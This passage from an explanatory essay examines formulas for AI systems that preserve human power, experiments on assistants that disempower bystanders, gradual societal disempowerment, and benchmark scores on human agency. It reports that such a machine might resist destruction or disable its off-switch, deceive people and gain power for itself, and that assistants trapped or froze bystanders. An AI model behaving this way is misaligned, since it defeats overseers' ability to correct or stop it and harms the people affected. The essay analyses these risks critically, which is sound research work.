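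The 2025 paper presents this as protecting a person's last choice between two options, but when ξ is 1, the protection holds only against gains to one other person. If taking Ana's bit raised two neighbours from 1 bit to 4 bits each, the score would rise from −log₂ 1.5 = −0.58 to −log₂ 1.125 = −0.17. In general, according to the 2026 paper, the protection holds against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with 1 bit each. To protect Ana against gains to a million people, ξ would have to be about 20. A person with 1 bit would then count about a million times as much as a person with 2 bits, so the machine would ignore nearly everyone except the least powerful.

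The formula for the long run combines the scores for each moment:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ^t 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

The sum runs over future times t, and E averages over possible outcomes. The discount factor γ makes later power count less, η penalises an uneven spread of power over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty. With η at 1, for example, having 2 bits of power this year and 2 next year scores better than having none this year and 4 next year.

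Heitzig and Potham want the machine to pick actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. In their formula, if the setting β is 5, an action that scores 1 bit higher than another is 2^5 = 32 times as likely, but one that scores a tenth of a bit higher is only about 1.4 times as likely. They do this because the machine's model of the world will contain errors, and because any formula for power will leave out something important that a machine might sacrifice if it always maximised its score. Random choice limits the harm from small errors in the formula, but it gives much less protection if a disastrous action scores several bits too high.

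### How such a machine would behave

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Their other predictions come from simple mathematical examples or informal argument:

- **Short menus.** A machine maximising Klyubin's empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's machine would offer fewer, because people make more mistakes with long lists. With ζ at 2, someone who picks the option they want 88 per cent of the time from a list of two would get a list of about six.
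- **Asking for confirmation.** If a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and is fairly patient, the machine would ask them to confirm once before acting.
- **Promises.** It would commit itself in advance to responding to orders in certain ways, because people can plan better if they know what it will do.
- **Resisting shutdown.** It would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, since they would then lose its help for good.

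The last of these is the most worrying. In one numerical example, the machine's help is worth 10 bits to a person, and the machine keeps the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in 11. A machine that considers itself very helpful therefore has a reason to disable its off-switch. Ana's power to dismiss her assistant without giving a reason was one of her best protections, and an objective meant to protect her power could remove it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this. They also say that the machine might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate, and might gain more power for itself than it gave to people.

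### When helping one person harms another

Most experiments on empowerment have involved one assistant and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, in which a user and a bystander each tried to reach a series of goals. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Yang and colleagues checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

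| What the assistant could do | Share of layouts where it disempowered the bystander: maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Nobody told the assistant to hinder the bystander, but in some layouts it stopped on the bystander's goal, and in others it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant predicted the user's future by assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

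These worlds are tiny, and the bystander never learned to respond. But anyone competing with Ana for the last place on a course would face a similar problem if her assistant could apply within a second of the place being advertised.

Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, using 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Somebody therefore has to decide how much of one person's success to give up for another's power. Heitzig and Potham's formula sets that trade-off, but their experiment involved only one person and so could not test it.

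### Losing control without a takeover

A whole society could lose power in a similar way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI seized power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour.

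If AI did most of the work, companies would no longer need workers, and workers would have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to protect their jobs. A firm that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't.

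Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but lose their influence over what the economy is for, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. They think making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough to prevent either. Ana's employer could replace her with a perfectly obedient system, and her own loyal AI assistant could find her the best job still available, but workers as a group would have lost their bargaining power. This is the main reason to measure the power of populations as well as of individual users.

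Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down, such as political movements against AI. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause major conflict before it arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that past regimes depended on human labour and so could not neglect people's basic needs indefinitely. Strikes work only while someone needs the strikers' labour, so resistance would probably be most effective early on.

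Heitzig and Potham's measure could miss much of this loss, because it starts from what each person can achieve alone. Suppose two parties each have an even chance of winning an election, and Ana's single vote makes practically no difference. If the possible goals are a victory for one party or the other, each has a probability of one half, and her power over the result is log₂ (0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. If one party abolished elections and ruled forever, the probabilities would be 1 and 0, and her measured power would rise by one bit, to log₂ 1 = 0.

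The formula gives this result because it rewards certainty, even about things a person can't control. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could measure the power of groups instead. A majority of voters acting together could bring about either election result, so they would have 1 bit of power, which they would lose if elections ended. A machine meant to prevent gradual disempowerment would need a measure like this, though someone would have to decide which groups to count.

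### Scoring today's assistants

No developer could calculate these formulas for everything a chat assistant might affect. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) took a more practical approach, scoring assistants on six kinds of behaviour. One language model wrote 500 test messages for each kind, and another graded the replies. The averages cover 25 models.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
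|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for important missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts the user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Helps without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, the user's partner | 33.0% |

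Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 per cent compared with 56.2 for Meta's. On leaving major decisions to the user, Anthropic's averaged 59.5 per cent and xAI's 17.8. Some Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent on social boundaries, but the newer Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 12.7. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, asked far more clarifying questions than most older ones. These models date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them.

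Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people grade some of the replies. The grading model agreed moderately with the average person, and more than individual people agreed with one another. So the grades are reasonably consistent, but people differ a lot over what it means to support someone's agency.

The test of major decisions matters most for Ana. In it, a user asks the model to make a choice, such as whether to quit a job, says they will act on the answer, and gives a reason for the model to decide, such as stress. The model loses marks if it decides for them. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that current models should not make such decisions after a single message. That assumption is sensible, but it becomes harder to defend as models' judgment improves, unless Ana has some other reason to decide for herself. The tests also cover only one message at a time, so an assistant could do well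 on all six tests and still take over forty areas of Ana's life. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to train models to maximise the scores.

### Power that people do not want

People often want less power. A monk gives up most of his options on purpose, and Ana would be happy never to think about her pension again. Even ordinary choices, such as having a child, buying a house or spending her savings on a course, would rule out many other options, so a machine that only preserved her options would have a reason to discourage all three.

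Heitzig and Potham reply that their machine would eventually obey an irreversible order, because otherwise the person would never have had that option. In their mathematical example, however, the machine has committed in advance to obey after a fixed number of confirmations. Without that commitment, it might put off Ana's order day after day, because each delay would keep her options open longer.

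The objective can also become paternalistic. Dead people have no power, so protecting power over a whole life can mean keeping cigarettes from a smoker. Heitzig and Potham expect their machine to provide the means of self-harm only if it predicts that the person will most probably not use them that way, and to be even more reluctant when other people are at risk. The caution about other people is easy to defend, but the caution about self-harm brings back Dworkin's goal of preserving freedom over a lifetime, along with Arneson's complaint that this goal would justify banning fried food.

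A machine could advise against Ana's retraining for similar reasons. She would have little money and few options for three years, and with a high η those years would count heavily against retraining, even if she had far more options afterwards. She may think three hard years are well worth it, but the people who set η would have decided otherwise.

### Options without the judgment to use them

Ana's power could rise while her judgment declined. Heitzig and Potham's C is her chance of reaching a goal with the machine's help, so an assistant that carried out all her requests would give her a high score even if she could do almost nothing alone. In a made-up example, she can reach any of 16 goals with the assistant, which gives her 4 bits of power. Without it, she can reach 8 goals (3 bits) if she has stayed in practice, but only 2 (1 bit) if she hasn't. If the assistant's calculation assumes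 it will always be available, both futures score 4 bits.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the machine assume that it might break down or turn against people at any time, which would give it a reason to keep Ana in practice. This addresses the danger of depending on a machine that fails, but it does less to address Mill's other concern. The formula measures how well Ana can pursue a goal but not how well she can decide which goals are worth having, so her score would not change if she took all her goals from the assistant.

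### Who decides what counts as power

All of these measures require somebody to choose a list of possible goals. If the list contains fifty kinds of holiday and one kind of career change, the machine will give more weight to holidays. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention that a machine with such an objective can also manipulate the choice of its own list, for example by favouring goals that are easy to provide.

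Heitzig and Potham's alternative is to count every possible future state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But the result depends on how finely the machine's model divides up the world. A model with 1,000 wallpapers but only two careers would again make wallpaper look more important. To correct this, its designers would have to say that careers matter more, which is the kind of judgment about what is good for Ana that the objective was supposed to avoid.

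They would still need to know less about Ana than a machine that aimed at her welfare would, because they could decide that careers matter more than wallpaper without deciding which career is best for her. If they got the list slightly wrong, she might have too many holidays and too few courses to choose from. She could still choose among those courses, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong theory of welfare might not let her choose at all.
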